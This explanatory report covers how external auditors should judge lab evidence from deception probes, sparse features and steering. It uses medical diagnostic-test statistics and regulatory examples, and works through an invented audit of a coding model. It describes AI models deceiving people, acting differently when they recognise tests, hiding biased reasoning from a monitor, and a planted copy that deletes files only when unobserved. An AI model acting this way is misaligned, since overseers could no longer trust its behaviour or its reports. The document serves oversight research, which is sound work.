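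A result with a high risk of bias can still be useful, so the reviewer also has to consider whether the bias probably raised or lowered the score. Choosing models that lie consistently and openly in their reasoning probably made the probe look better, and it still did poorly. The study is therefore fairly good evidence against relying on this probe, even though some wrong labels may have lowered its score. If the probe had scored 0.95, the same faults would have made the result hard to trust.

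Medical studies often do badly on these checks too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma* used QUADAS-3 on 28 accuracy estimates for a stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer. It rated 20 at high risk of bias for participants, 16 for the target condition, 13 for the index test and 11 for the analysis. In some studies, researchers had chosen the threshold after seeing the results or excluded unclear results. If a test gives 70 right answers, 10 wrong and 20 unclear in 100 sick people, its sensitivity is 70%, but excluding the unclear results raises it to 88%. A lab that drops ambiguous transcripts before scoring a probe could inflate its figures in the same way.

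### How doctors misjudge positive results

Doctors may understand a study and still misread a patient's result. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) describes asking 160 gynaecologists, at the start of a training session, how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer. They knew that 1% of women in the region had breast cancer, that the test detected 90% of cancers, and that 9% of women without cancer also tested positive. The right answer is about 9%, but 60% of the doctors said 80–90% and 19% said 1%.

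Only 21% of the doctors chose the best answer. They had four options, so random guessing would have done slightly better, at 25% (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, *Knowing Your Chances*). After the session, 87% could work out the answer.

The session taught them to use natural frequencies, which are counts that start from a whole population. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 also test positive, so 9 of the roughly 98 positive results are correct. These counts already reflect how common cancer is, whereas a doctor working with sensitivity and the false positive rate as percentages has to factor it in separately. Writing "9 in 10" instead of "90%" doesn't help in the same way. A lab should therefore report how many deceptive and honest transcripts its probe would flag among, say, 100,000 transcripts from ordinary use.

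The gynaecologists' improvement is impressive, but there was no comparison group, and they were tested at the end of the session, so the result doesn't show what they remembered months later. Other studies have compared groups. *Simple tools for understanding risks* describes one with 48 doctors who had an average of 14 years' experience. Half were given a similar problem in percentages, and their answers ranged from 1% to 90%. Most of those given natural frequencies were right or close. In another study, obstetricians estimated the chance that an unborn child had Down's syndrome after a positive test. One of the 21 given percentages was right, compared with 13 of the 20 given natural frequencies.

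But natural frequencies alone are not enough for most people. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* cites a meta-analysis of 35 studies in which about 24% of answers were right with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The gynaecologists had also received instruction and practice, which may explain much of why they did better. The method may still suit auditors without medical training. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, it has helped judges, lawyers and law students understand what a DNA match means.

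Natural frequencies are less convenient when someone has to combine several tests, such as a probe and an NLA. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, tested an alternative with 329 students. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate:

$$\text{odds after a positive result}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

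For the mammogram, the ratio is 90/9 = 10, so a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. A second positive result from an equally good, independent test would raise them to 100:99, or about 50%. But if two tools both respond to exam formatting, the second flag adds little evidence.

Correct arithmetic also cannot make up for a wrong estimate of how likely a condition was before the test. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports a survey of 414 doctors in Istanbul about six common situations, such as a possible case of pneumonia. In all six, the doctors overestimated the probability of the diagnosis both before and after a test. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* found the same among US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Researchers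 could check those estimates against published research, but an auditor has no published figure for how often a new model deceives people. The auditor should therefore calculate how likely a flag is to be correct under several assumed rates of deception.

### Whether training changes practice

Clinical experience does not reliably teach doctors to interpret tests. *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* reviewed studies of this skill. Two found no difference between medical students and qualified doctors. In another, 29% of newly qualified doctors accurately estimated the probability of disease after a test, compared with 15% of more experienced doctors. Two studies found that doctors with research experience were better at it, although people who choose research careers may have been better at statistics to begin with. Like clinical experience, years of reading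 labs' reports may not teach an auditor to judge them.

Critical appraisal courses teach doctors to find the flaws in published studies. A 2011 Cochrane review by Tanya Horsley and colleagues found only three randomised trials of such courses, with 272 participants. The trials reported some gains in knowledge, but none measured whether doctors treated patients differently or whether patients did better.

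In 2004, Arri Coomarasamy and Khalid Khan reviewed 23 studies of teaching in evidence-based medicine, which includes critical appraisal. They found that separate courses improved doctors' knowledge but not their skills, attitudes or behaviour, while teaching during clinical work improved all four. Most of the studies were not randomised, so the doctors or hospitals that chose teaching during clinical work may have differed in other ways. Still, it would make sense to train auditors on real reports from labs, with an experienced colleague checking their conclusions. Whoever runs the training should measure whether auditors find more faults in their next reviews, since a quiz would test only their knowledge.

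### How regulators divide the work

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), teams of physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists review the evidence for new drugs. The statistician judges whether the trials support the claimed benefit, and the physician judges whether that benefit would matter to patients and justify the side effects. Companies submit data on individual patients, so the statistician can repeat the company's analysis and change its assumptions, for example about patients who dropped out. Stein and colleagues report that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the FDA's auditing teams.

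The FDA's review of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, shows the strengths and limits of this arrangement. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. With fuller data, one trial suggested a benefit at a high dose and the other did not. The FDA's clinical reviewers were favourable, but its statistical reviewer thought the evidence was too weak, and the agency published both views. Of 11 outside advisers, ten voted against treating the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced amyloid plaques in the brain, which the agency judged reasonably likely to help patients.

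The statistician could disagree based on the data, and outsiders could see why, but neither could stop the approval. AI auditors could face a similar dispute, because training can lower a model's score on a deception probe without making the model more honest.

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies, most of them private, check medical devices that carry more than minimal risk before manufacturers can sell them. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and national authorities decide which kinds of device each body may assess. Under Annex VII of the Medical Device Regulation, a person who reviews a product's technical file for a notified body needs a relevant degree and four years' experience with healthcare products or in related work. Two of those years must involve the design, manufacture, testing or use of the device or technology being assessed, or the scientific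 questions it raises. The notified body must document why each person is qualified for each type of work.

Notified bodies may hire outside experts, but they must be competent enough to check the experts' opinions and make the final decision themselves. Auditing standards require much the same of accountants who use specialists. Annex VII goes further by requiring this competence for each type of device and technology. An equivalent rule for AI would bar someone who had worked only with linear probes from approving a lab's evidence from an NLA.

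Such rules can require more qualified assessors than there are. The Medical Device Regulation required every notified body to get a new designation under stricter requirements. When it took effect in May 2021, about 20 had one, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. About 17,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. In March 2023, the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, to avoid shortages in hospitals.

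A lack of qualified staff was one cause of the problem. Designating notified bodies was also slow, and the Commission found that many manufacturers were not ready to apply. The figures do not separate these causes, but the EU set requirements before it had the capacity to apply them, and then had to postpone them. The postponement kept familiar devices on sale under their old certificates, whereas a similar delay for AI could allow labs to release new models that nobody outside the lab had examined.

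### Why a hidden intention is harder to confirm than a disease

A biopsy can show that a scan missed a tumour, but researchers rarely have a comparable way to check a model's intentions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something.

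They discuss a model that another team trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned to conceal its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants. The summaries could look the same either way, so a researcher would not know whether a perfect deception detector should flag them.

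Researchers can test whether deception is strategic or habitual by changing what the model believes about its audience. A poker player who bluffs strategically will bluff less against someone who always calls, while one who bluffs out of habit will not adjust. Such experiments are harder with language models, because a prompt that asks for deception may lead the model to play a role, and some prompts seem to change what the model believes.

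Many researchers avoid these questions by labelling each reply according to the instruction the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often that label matches whether the model lied, in trials where obeying the deceptive instruction means giving a false answer. If half the trials use each instruction,

$$\text{share of correct labels}=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

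where *d* is how often the model lies under each instruction. A model that lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive would give labels that are right only 77.5% of the time. A doctor would hesitate to rely on a test whose reference standard was wrong for more than one patient in five.

No blood test can confirm depression, so researchers compare a questionnaire with the judgement of trained interviewers. AI researchers can similarly combine several kinds of evidence. Cooney and colleagues suggest looking at what a model does in other situations, what its activations contain and how its developers trained it. But if a lab uses a sparse feature to label replies as lies, then tests a probe on the same activations against those labels, the feature and the probe could make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other.

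Test sets for lie detectors also have a circularity that more data can't remove. To include a lie, researchers have to show that the model knew the truth, so they need some method that can detect the lie. Lies that no current method can detect never enter the set, although they may be the most dangerous. A capable model might also recognise the test and tell more obvious lies than it would in real use. Cooney and colleagues know of no direct study of this in lie detection, but if it happened, the measured sensitivity would overstate how well the detector works in the cases that matter most.

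## Which skills each member of an audit team needs

A lie detector's results can mislead because of faulty labels, weak statistics, coding errors, or poor reasoning from the results to a safety claim. Few people can check for all of these, so auditors usually work in teams. The official decides what to do about the model, for example whether a regulator should accept the lab's claim. The lead auditor runs the audit and writes the verdict, and a technical specialist examines the model's internals. A reviewer who took no part in the audit checks the verdict before the official relies on it.

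### Four levels of skill

Reading a result correctly means being able to state what a lab measured and what follows from it. To test this skill, an examiner could describe a probe that catches 60% of known cases, has a false positive rate of 1%, and flagged 12 of 1,000 transcripts. A candidate with the skill will see that about 10 flags are likely even if none of the transcripts contains a real case, so 12 flags are very weak evidence that any of them does.

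Questioning a result means thinking of another explanation for it and asking for the evidence that would rule that explanation out. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) gives an example from physics. In 2000, the sociologist Harry Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a gravitational-wave project with 4-kilometre instruments. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which the large instruments would use. It had not, and Barish agreed that the new set-up could add noise, though he saw this as a technical nuisance rather than a fundamental obstacle.

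LIGO later reached its planned sensitivity, but Collins's question was still a good one, and he could ask it without being able to measure the noise himself. An auditor could similarly ask whether a lab tested its probe on the released version of the model. To test this skill, an examiner could hide a fault in a realistic file and see whether the candidate asks for the evidence that would expose it.

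Re-running a result means repeating the lab's procedure with its code and data, and explaining any difference from the reported result. To test this skill, the examiner could give the candidate code with a known error. The mistake Cooney and colleagues found in the code for Apollo Research's probe would be a good choice, because it made the probe look much better than it was.

Designing a better test matters when the lab ran its own test properly but the test cannot settle the question. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Re-running poor tests only reproduces poor results. To assess this skill, an examiner could give the candidate two versions of a model, one with a planted problem, and check whether the candidate's test distinguishes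 them.

A person can have a higher skill without the lower ones. For example, a good programmer might reproduce a probe's score exactly without noticing that half of the statements counted as lies were true.

### Who needs which level

The table shows a reasonable way to divide these levels among roles when an audit file relies on interpretability evidence, though no existing rule assigns them. Threat modelling means working out how a model could cause harm and what would have to go wrong first. Argument analysis means finding the premises that a conclusion depends on. For these two skills, "re-run" means reaching one's own conclusion from the lab's evidence.

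| Skill | Official | Lead auditor | Specialist | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Read | Re-run | Re-run | Design |
| Causal inference | Read | Question | Design | Design |
| Machine-learning engineering | None | Read | Re-run | Read |
| Interpretability practice | Read | Question | Design | Question |
| Threat modelling | Question | Design | Question | Question |
| Argument analysis | Question | Re-run | Question | Re-run |

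The official needs more than basic reading in the last two rows because the decision depends on them. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. The claims match the four questions about subversion that its team is examining at OpenAI, and only one concerns how a model behaves in tests. An official without technical training can notice that a file about behaviour in tests leaves out the other three.

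Officials can also judge the source of a claim. Collins and Evans, in *Third Wave of Science Studies*, point out that people with little scientific knowledge can still ask whether someone has made unreliable claims before or whether a claim is suspiciously self-serving. These questions help officials decide where to look harder, but even an honest lab can make mistakes.

The lead auditor has to find the assumptions that the lab has not stated. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as the assumption that the test tasks are a good substitute for the real danger. It also argues that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. Developers and evaluators often leave them out altogether. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) examined 20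 evaluation reports on advanced models and found that 18 discussed limitations but only 12 mentioned assumptions.

A lead auditor should probably have done experiments in a field related to interpretability, but does not need to have trained an SAE. Collins and Evans similarly argue that managers of large scientific projects, who cannot be experts in every science they coordinate, need experience of contributing to a related science. They call this referred expertise. A lead auditor with this experience would know, for instance, how easily researchers can choose a threshold that makes their results look better.

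The reviewer needs to know how to design experiments, so that they can notice when the team has left out one it should have run. Less experience with interpretability may even help, because an outsider may question habits that specialists take for granted.

Many audits also need skills not listed in the table. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessors inside labs cover at least the monitoring of AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. The first two require security engineers, even if the team already has experts on probes.

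### How deep the team's expertise has to go

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants audit teams to have the same roles as development teams. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argues that a team cannot audit a development role that none of its members has. On this view, a team without an interpretability researcher is not qualified to judge an SAE.

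Financial auditors, by contrast, rely on specialists for what they cannot do themselves. Collins and Evans offer a theory of why this could work. They distinguish interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field with its practitioners, from contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work. They argue that people can learn to make technical judgements as well as practitioners do just by spending enough time talking with them.

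Collins is their main example. After nearly ten years among gravitational wave physicists, he passed as one in a test in which a panel judged answers to technical questions. But the test excluded mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove stylistic clues. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of the physicists' data analysis for himself, he got into a heated argument with them, and he and Evans now call the attempt futile. His experience is fairly good evidence that someone can question a result without being able to do the research, but it gives no reason to think that such a person could re-run the analysis behind it.

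It also took him a long time. A week's course on interpretability would not give a lead auditor this kind of expertise, and Collins and Evans warn against people claiming it without showing they have it. Critics think the concept is too loose. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins puts activists, journalists and some science administrators on the same level as people who have studied a field closely.

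Neither view fully fits interpretability. Chiodo's is right about faults that can be found only by doing the work. Korznikov and colleagues had to train SAEs with random parts to discover how well they scored, and the threshold error in the Apollo probe was visible only in the code. But finding other faults required no experience of the lab's own jobs. Chen's rule of counting marked words, for example, is the kind of baseline any good statistician might try, and METR challenged Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 without repeating its interpretability work. An audit team with the same roles as the lab might also miss the same faults.

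Strict matching would also be hard to achieve. Chiodo's rule does not require equal numbers, because one person can fill several roles. But Apollo Research has only six people for its assessment inside OpenAI, and they could hardly have experience of every job that affects how OpenAI trains, tests and uses its models.

A weakness of the specialist model is that a lead auditor who hires one specialist may hear only one side of a dispute without realising it, because interpretability has no settled standards like those for actuaries. Even for capability tests, which are better established, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the labs' industry body, acknowledges that a lack of technical standards leads assessors to design their studies inconsistently.

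The lead auditor may also be more confident than the specialists. Collins and Evans found that scientists just outside a field often become certain about a result before the people working on it do, because they learn about it from summaries that omit the doubts. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their 2007 book, adds that a popular understanding of a science is suitable only when the science is settled. Reading the research papers is better but may not show which results the field takes seriously. A lead auditor should therefore talk to researchers who disagree about a method before relying on it.

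Chiodo thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. This makes interactional expertise more important, since auditors learn little from interviewing a lab's researchers if they cannot ask the kind of question Collins asked Barish.

The more a safety claim relies on interpretability evidence, the more technical depth the audit team should have. If the lab would still make the claim without its steering results, a lead auditor who can question those results is probably enough. If the claim would be unsupported without them, the team needs someone who has run steering experiments, and preferably a second specialist who is sceptical of the method.

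### What existing rules require of evaluators

The European Commission (2025) published a code of practice that AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter covers the people who evaluate a model for a serious risk such as loss of control. A team must combine "technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge of the systemic risk". The appendix gives three kinds of qualification as a guide:

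- "a PhD, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience" that bears on the risk
- work on "a published, and peer-reviewed or widely used, model evaluation method" for that risk
- "three years of work-experience in a field directly relevant" to it, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent external evaluators to have "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations". They must have proper information security and agree to protect any confidential information they need to access. If a lab searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot find qualified evaluators, it may go without them but must account for the added uncertainty.

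Neither appendix names interpretability. Appendix 3.4 mentions activations and gradients only as things a lab should give evaluators access to where appropriate. A lab could therefore follow the code by giving activations to evaluators who have never analysed any. The code's examples of evaluation methods, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include benchmarks, adversarial testing and models with planted problems, but not probes or features.

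An interpretability researcher could still qualify, since studying how models deceive people is relevant to loss of control. The code's requirements for tests also cover some of the other skills in the table. Evaluations must be free of methodological faults that could undermine the results, and labs can show this with large enough samples, controls for confounding variables and blinded human judges. Lab staff and outside evaluators would struggle to meet these requirements without knowing statistics and causal inference.

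The code's emphasis on credentials is less useful. Collins and Evans note that the scientists at the centre of a specialised field differ from their colleagues in experience rather than formal qualifications. A PhD in machine learning does not show that someone can find an error in a probe's code. Labs must explain to the regulator how their chosen evaluator meets the criteria, and they could give better evidence by describing similar results the evaluator has re-run.

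Evaluators' own principles are even less specific about skills. More than 100 people, including the heads of several evaluation organisations, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks labs to admit several organisations, "each with deep relevant technical expertise", but does not define that expertise or mention interpretability. Most of it concerns independence, transparency, access and protection from retaliation. Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) mentions interpretability, but as one of the subjects on which the organisation advises governments.

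Readers of an evaluation often cannot tell what its evaluators were qualified to do. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, 12 gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, and only three gave their background, such as previous evaluations. Staufer and colleagues propose that every report include this information, in anonymous form if necessary. For interpretability evidence, the most useful addition would be a list of the results someone outside the lab had re-run.

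### One file from start to finish

In this invented case, a lab tells a regulator that its coding model does not behave differently when tested. The evidence comes from 200 tests in which the model has a chance to delete files without permission:

- **Probe:** a probe for test awareness flagged 4 of the 200 transcripts.
- **Feature analysis:** three sparse features with labels about testing were inactive in all 200.
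- **Steering:** the model deleted files in 6 of the 200 tests. The lab then suppressed the probe's direction and repeated the tests, and the model deleted files in 9. The difference was not statistically significant.

The official notices that the claim is about behaviour, while the first two results concern only whether the model recognised a test. The official also sees that each test lasts a few minutes, although the lab plans to sell the model for day-long coding sessions. The official can notice both things without knowing how a probe works.

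The lead auditor finds that the lab's three results undermine each other. If the probe and the features are right, the model almost never recognised a test. Suppressing its awareness of being tested would then change very little, and the steering result could not show how the model behaves when it recognises a test. If the probe and the features are wrong, two of the three results cannot be used as evidence.

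The steering test was also too small. The deletion rate rose from 3% to 4.5%, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly

$$0.015\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times0.97}{200}+\frac{0.045\times0.955}{200}}\approx0.015\pm0.037$$

The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The lab would need about 750 tests with steering and 750 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 3% to 6%. The lead auditor also asks how often the probe and the features respond to obvious tests, and how much awareness was left after steering, but the lab doesn't know.

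The specialist can find out, given access to the model and the lab's code. On 50 prompts that openly announce a test, the three features stay inactive 44 times, so their inactivity in the lab's tests means little. The specialist then trains a new probe on a later layer while the steering is on, and it separates tests from real sessions as accurately as it would without steering. The lab had suppressed the direction in only one layer, and later layers had rebuilt the signal. The lead auditor knew to ask about both problems but could not have found the answers.

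The specialist also finds an error that nobody could have suspected from the file. The lab's code applied the probe only at the end of the opening prompt, before the model had opened any files. In many tests the giveaway was in those files, for example a customer list full of made-up names. When the specialist applies the probe at every turn, it flags 61 of the 200 transcripts instead of 4.

The lead auditor writes in the draft verdict that the model recognised 61 of the tests. The independent reviewer objects that checking every turn gives the probe many more chances to raise a false flag, and asks for the same measurement on 200 real coding sessions of similar length. The probe flags 38 of them. It flags tests more often than real sessions, but most of the 61 flags may still be false. The audit team had corrected the lab's error but made a new one, which the reviewer could see without ever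 having trained a probe.

The specialist and the reviewer then design a better steering test. They have the lab train a copy of the model to delete files only when it believes nobody is testing it. This copy deletes nothing in the ordinary tests. With the lab's original steering, it deletes files in 8 of 200 tests, so that method would miss most behaviour of this kind. When the specialist suppresses the direction in every layer, the copy deletes files in 120 of 200 tests and still codes normally.

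The lab applies the improved method to the real model, with 750 tests in each condition. The model deletes files 24 times without steering and 27 times with it. An increase of more than about 2 percentage points is now unlikely, at least if the real model's awareness is as easy to suppress as the copy's. The lead auditor narrows the lab's claim to say that in short coding tasks the model deletes files about equally often whether or not it recognises a test. The official accepts this claim and asks the lab for new evidence before it sells the model for day-long sessions.

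## What access auditors need to check the evidence themselves

The specialist in this invented case needed three kinds of access: the ability to run new prompts, activations from a later layer, and the lab's code. Labs seldom offer everything, so auditors have to know which kind of access each question requires.

### What each kind of access allows

The table uses a probe for test awareness as its example.

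| Access | What a skilled auditor can do | What the auditor still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Check whether the conclusion follows, and redo simple statistics | Whether the figures are right |
| Question staff | Learn which other layers, thresholds and steering strengths the lab tried | Mistakes the staff have not noticed |
| Inspect data and code | Find wrong labels, or a threshold that the code sets incorrectly | How the probe responds to texts the lab never tried |
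| Query the probe | Submit new texts, such as ordinary requests rewritten as exam questions, and see their scores | Whether another probe or layer would give a different answer |
| Obtain activations | Train a second probe or an SAE, and run controls such as random labels | Whether the model uses what the probe detects |
| Steer the model | Suppress a direction, see whether behaviour changes, and repeat with control directions | What other interventions, such as ablating a circuit, would show |
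| Hold the weights | Run all these experiments without asking, and train a copy with a planted problem | What happened in training, and whether the lab released this version |

The later rows do not replace the earlier ones. An auditor with a model's weights but not the lab's code could build an excellent new probe without discovering why the lab's probe gave the wrong answer.

Activations also take up a lot of space. Take a model with 80 layers and 5,000 numbers in each activation. A coding session of 10,000 tokens produces

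$$80\times 5{,}000\times 10{,}000 = 4\text{ billion numbers,}$$

or about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. For 200 sessions that is 1.6 terabytes. The auditor can ask for only a few layers and tokens, at the risk of missing the signal, or can work where the model runs.

### Scales for access and assurance

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the lab tells them about it and how long they have. Between black-box and white-box access they place grey-box access, which includes seeing the probability of each token the model writes. They then define three access levels:

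- **AL1:** evaluators query the model, read its chain of thought, switch off its safety filters and test versions without safety training. They learn the system prompt and which safeguards exist, and have at least 20 business days.
- **AL2:** evaluators can also train the model on their own data and see token probabilities. The lab describes its internal evaluations in detail.
- **AL3:** evaluators also get activations and gradients, the lab's full evaluation reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data. They have more than 20 business days.

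On this scale, an auditor can check most interpretability evidence only at AL3. Charnock and colleagues list a limited view of activations among grey-box methods, but they leave it out of AL2. They wrote in January 2026 that AL2 was clearly feasible for labs, and that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a model with private weights. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week or less, and white-box methods generally take longer to set up than ordinary tests.

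Brundage and colleagues use four AI assurance levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit can give in its conclusion. The levels cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Access to models | What auditors take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries, chain of thought and logits, for weeks or a few months | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 |
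| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access to the main systems, for months | That the parts they sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, over several years | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Weights, training data and tamper-evident records, continuously | Very little, such as the security of long-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

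Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At AAL-2, auditors re-run a sample of the company's evaluations and use some access to internals to investigate whether a model underperforms on purpose. AAL-3 is the first level to include comprehensive interpretability research. They thought that AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

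When negotiating access, auditors can easily overlook how much they will have to trust the lab. If a lab sends an auditor a file of activations, the auditor has to trust that they came from the right model and the right prompts. A dishonest lab could send activations from a harmless prompt instead, and a careless one could do the same by accident.

### What access buys in experiments

In a 2025 auditing game, researchers at Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find it. The objective, which the later NLA study also used, was to exploit supposed biases in reward models. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API, the interface that software uses to reach it, and failed.

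Goyal and colleagues cite the game as a case where access made the difference. The result is suggestive, but only one team had restricted access, and it may have been less lucky. The other teams received both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. The training data probably mattered a lot. In the NLA study, AI agents that could examine the model's internals but not its training data found the objective in at most 15% of attempts.

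Goyal and colleagues varied access more systematically in November 2026, along with the amount of data and computing power. Their "auditor" was a small neural network trained to do one audit task with the information they gave it. They started with a model's outputs, then added its raw scores or token probabilities, then its layers one at a time from the output backwards. They repeated each combination 64 times.

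The first task was to estimate unfairness, measured as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the gap is 0.10. Across 1,650 small models, asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's network was large enough to use the answers. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, and an auditor can estimate it well by collecting enough of them.

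In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose inputs that were similar to the original but led to the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power they had. Access to raw scores raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, access to the layer nearest the output by another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input by 0.05. Even with access to every layer, the average AUROC was only about 0.7.

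The models in this task were tiny, with five input numbers each, so the figures provide little evidence about language models. But the layer nearest the input probably helped because it retains the most information about the input. For the same reason, an auditor who receives activations from a lab could ask for some from early layers to check that they match the prompts.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with public weights, using Liars' Bench. Access to the layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data usually did not make up for a lack of access. With 3,000 transcripts and no layers, the AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it was 0.98. For the Mistral model, however, more data could replace access, and deeper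 layers kept helping.

If a lab shares activations from only one late layer, that could be enough for a probe that looks for a familiar kind of lie, but other tools, such as NLAs, depend more on which layer is used.

More access did not always help detectors catch unfamiliar lies. On wrong multiple-choice answers that models gave under harmful pressure, the detectors did best with token probabilities and no layers, and slightly worse as the researchers added layers. Token probabilities gave a detector only eight numbers per reply, which describe how confident the model was and have little to do with the type of lie. Each layer gave it 256 numbers, which left much more room to learn peculiarities of the requested lies in its training data, perhaps including traces of the request itself.

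This part of the result is shaky because many of the labels in that setting may be wrong. On most of the other unfamiliar lies, more layers generally helped, though less than on familiar ones. The explanation is still plausible, and it fits an earlier study cited in the paper, where white-box deception probes only slightly outperformed black-box ones. Auditors who have access to activations still need examples of the kind of lie they want to find.

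The experiments also leave out much of what auditors can do with access. The simulated auditor never steered a model, read its code or spoke to anyone who built it. Goyal and colleagues point out that a better method might achieve more with the same access.

### What evaluators want

Apollo Research made three demands in May 2026 in its joint policy paper with AVERI, the auditing research organisation where Miles Brundage works.

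Apollo and AVERI recommend that evaluators of loss-of-control risks receive a model's activations, its raw chains of thought, permission to train it further and versions with fewer safeguards. They want official guidelines to treat this access as the state of the art under the EU's code of practice. Only four months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had classed access to activations as beyond the state of the art. The difference matters because a lab could meet Charnock and colleagues' AL2 without letting anyone outside run a probe.

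The second is access to a steerable endpoint, a version of the model that an evaluator can query while suppressing its awareness of being tested. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview this way, and an outside evaluator with such an endpoint could repeat its tests with different scenarios. But if the endpoint offers only the lab's own steering direction, the evaluator cannot test whether that direction also affects the model's ability to recognise harmful requests. To test this, the evaluator would need to supply other directions of the same strength and choose the layers.

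The third demand is parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the lab's own evaluators used, unless the lab can show that they don't need it. This is hard to argue against when a lab cites a steering experiment in its safety case. As a general rule, though, it requires the least access from labs that study their models least, because a lab that never examines its model's internals would owe outsiders no access to them. GovAI proposes a broader rule, under which evaluators would get any information they request unless the lab explains a specific reason for refusing.

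### Why labs hold back

Labs have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Charnock and colleagues write that model access can itself leak secrets. Researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's size from token probabilities alone, and activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of a model. Evaluators who work with several labs might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

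These dangers depend on the kind of access. A leaked copy of the weights would let others run the model with its safeguards removed, and the lab could not take it back. But if an auditor queries a probe on 200 transcripts and gets one score for each, the lab has disclosed only 200 numbers. A lab that refuses both kinds of access for the same reason is probably being too cautious about the probe queries.

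*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators need to keep their test questions private. If a lab can read the prompts an auditor sends, it could train its next model on them, and a good score would then mean less.

Structured access is one of several arrangements that try to protect both the lab and the auditor. The model stays on the lab's servers, and the auditor sends instructions through an interface, for example to return the activations at layer 40 or to suppress a certain direction. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who argue for going beyond black-box tests, examine how to secure such remote evaluations.

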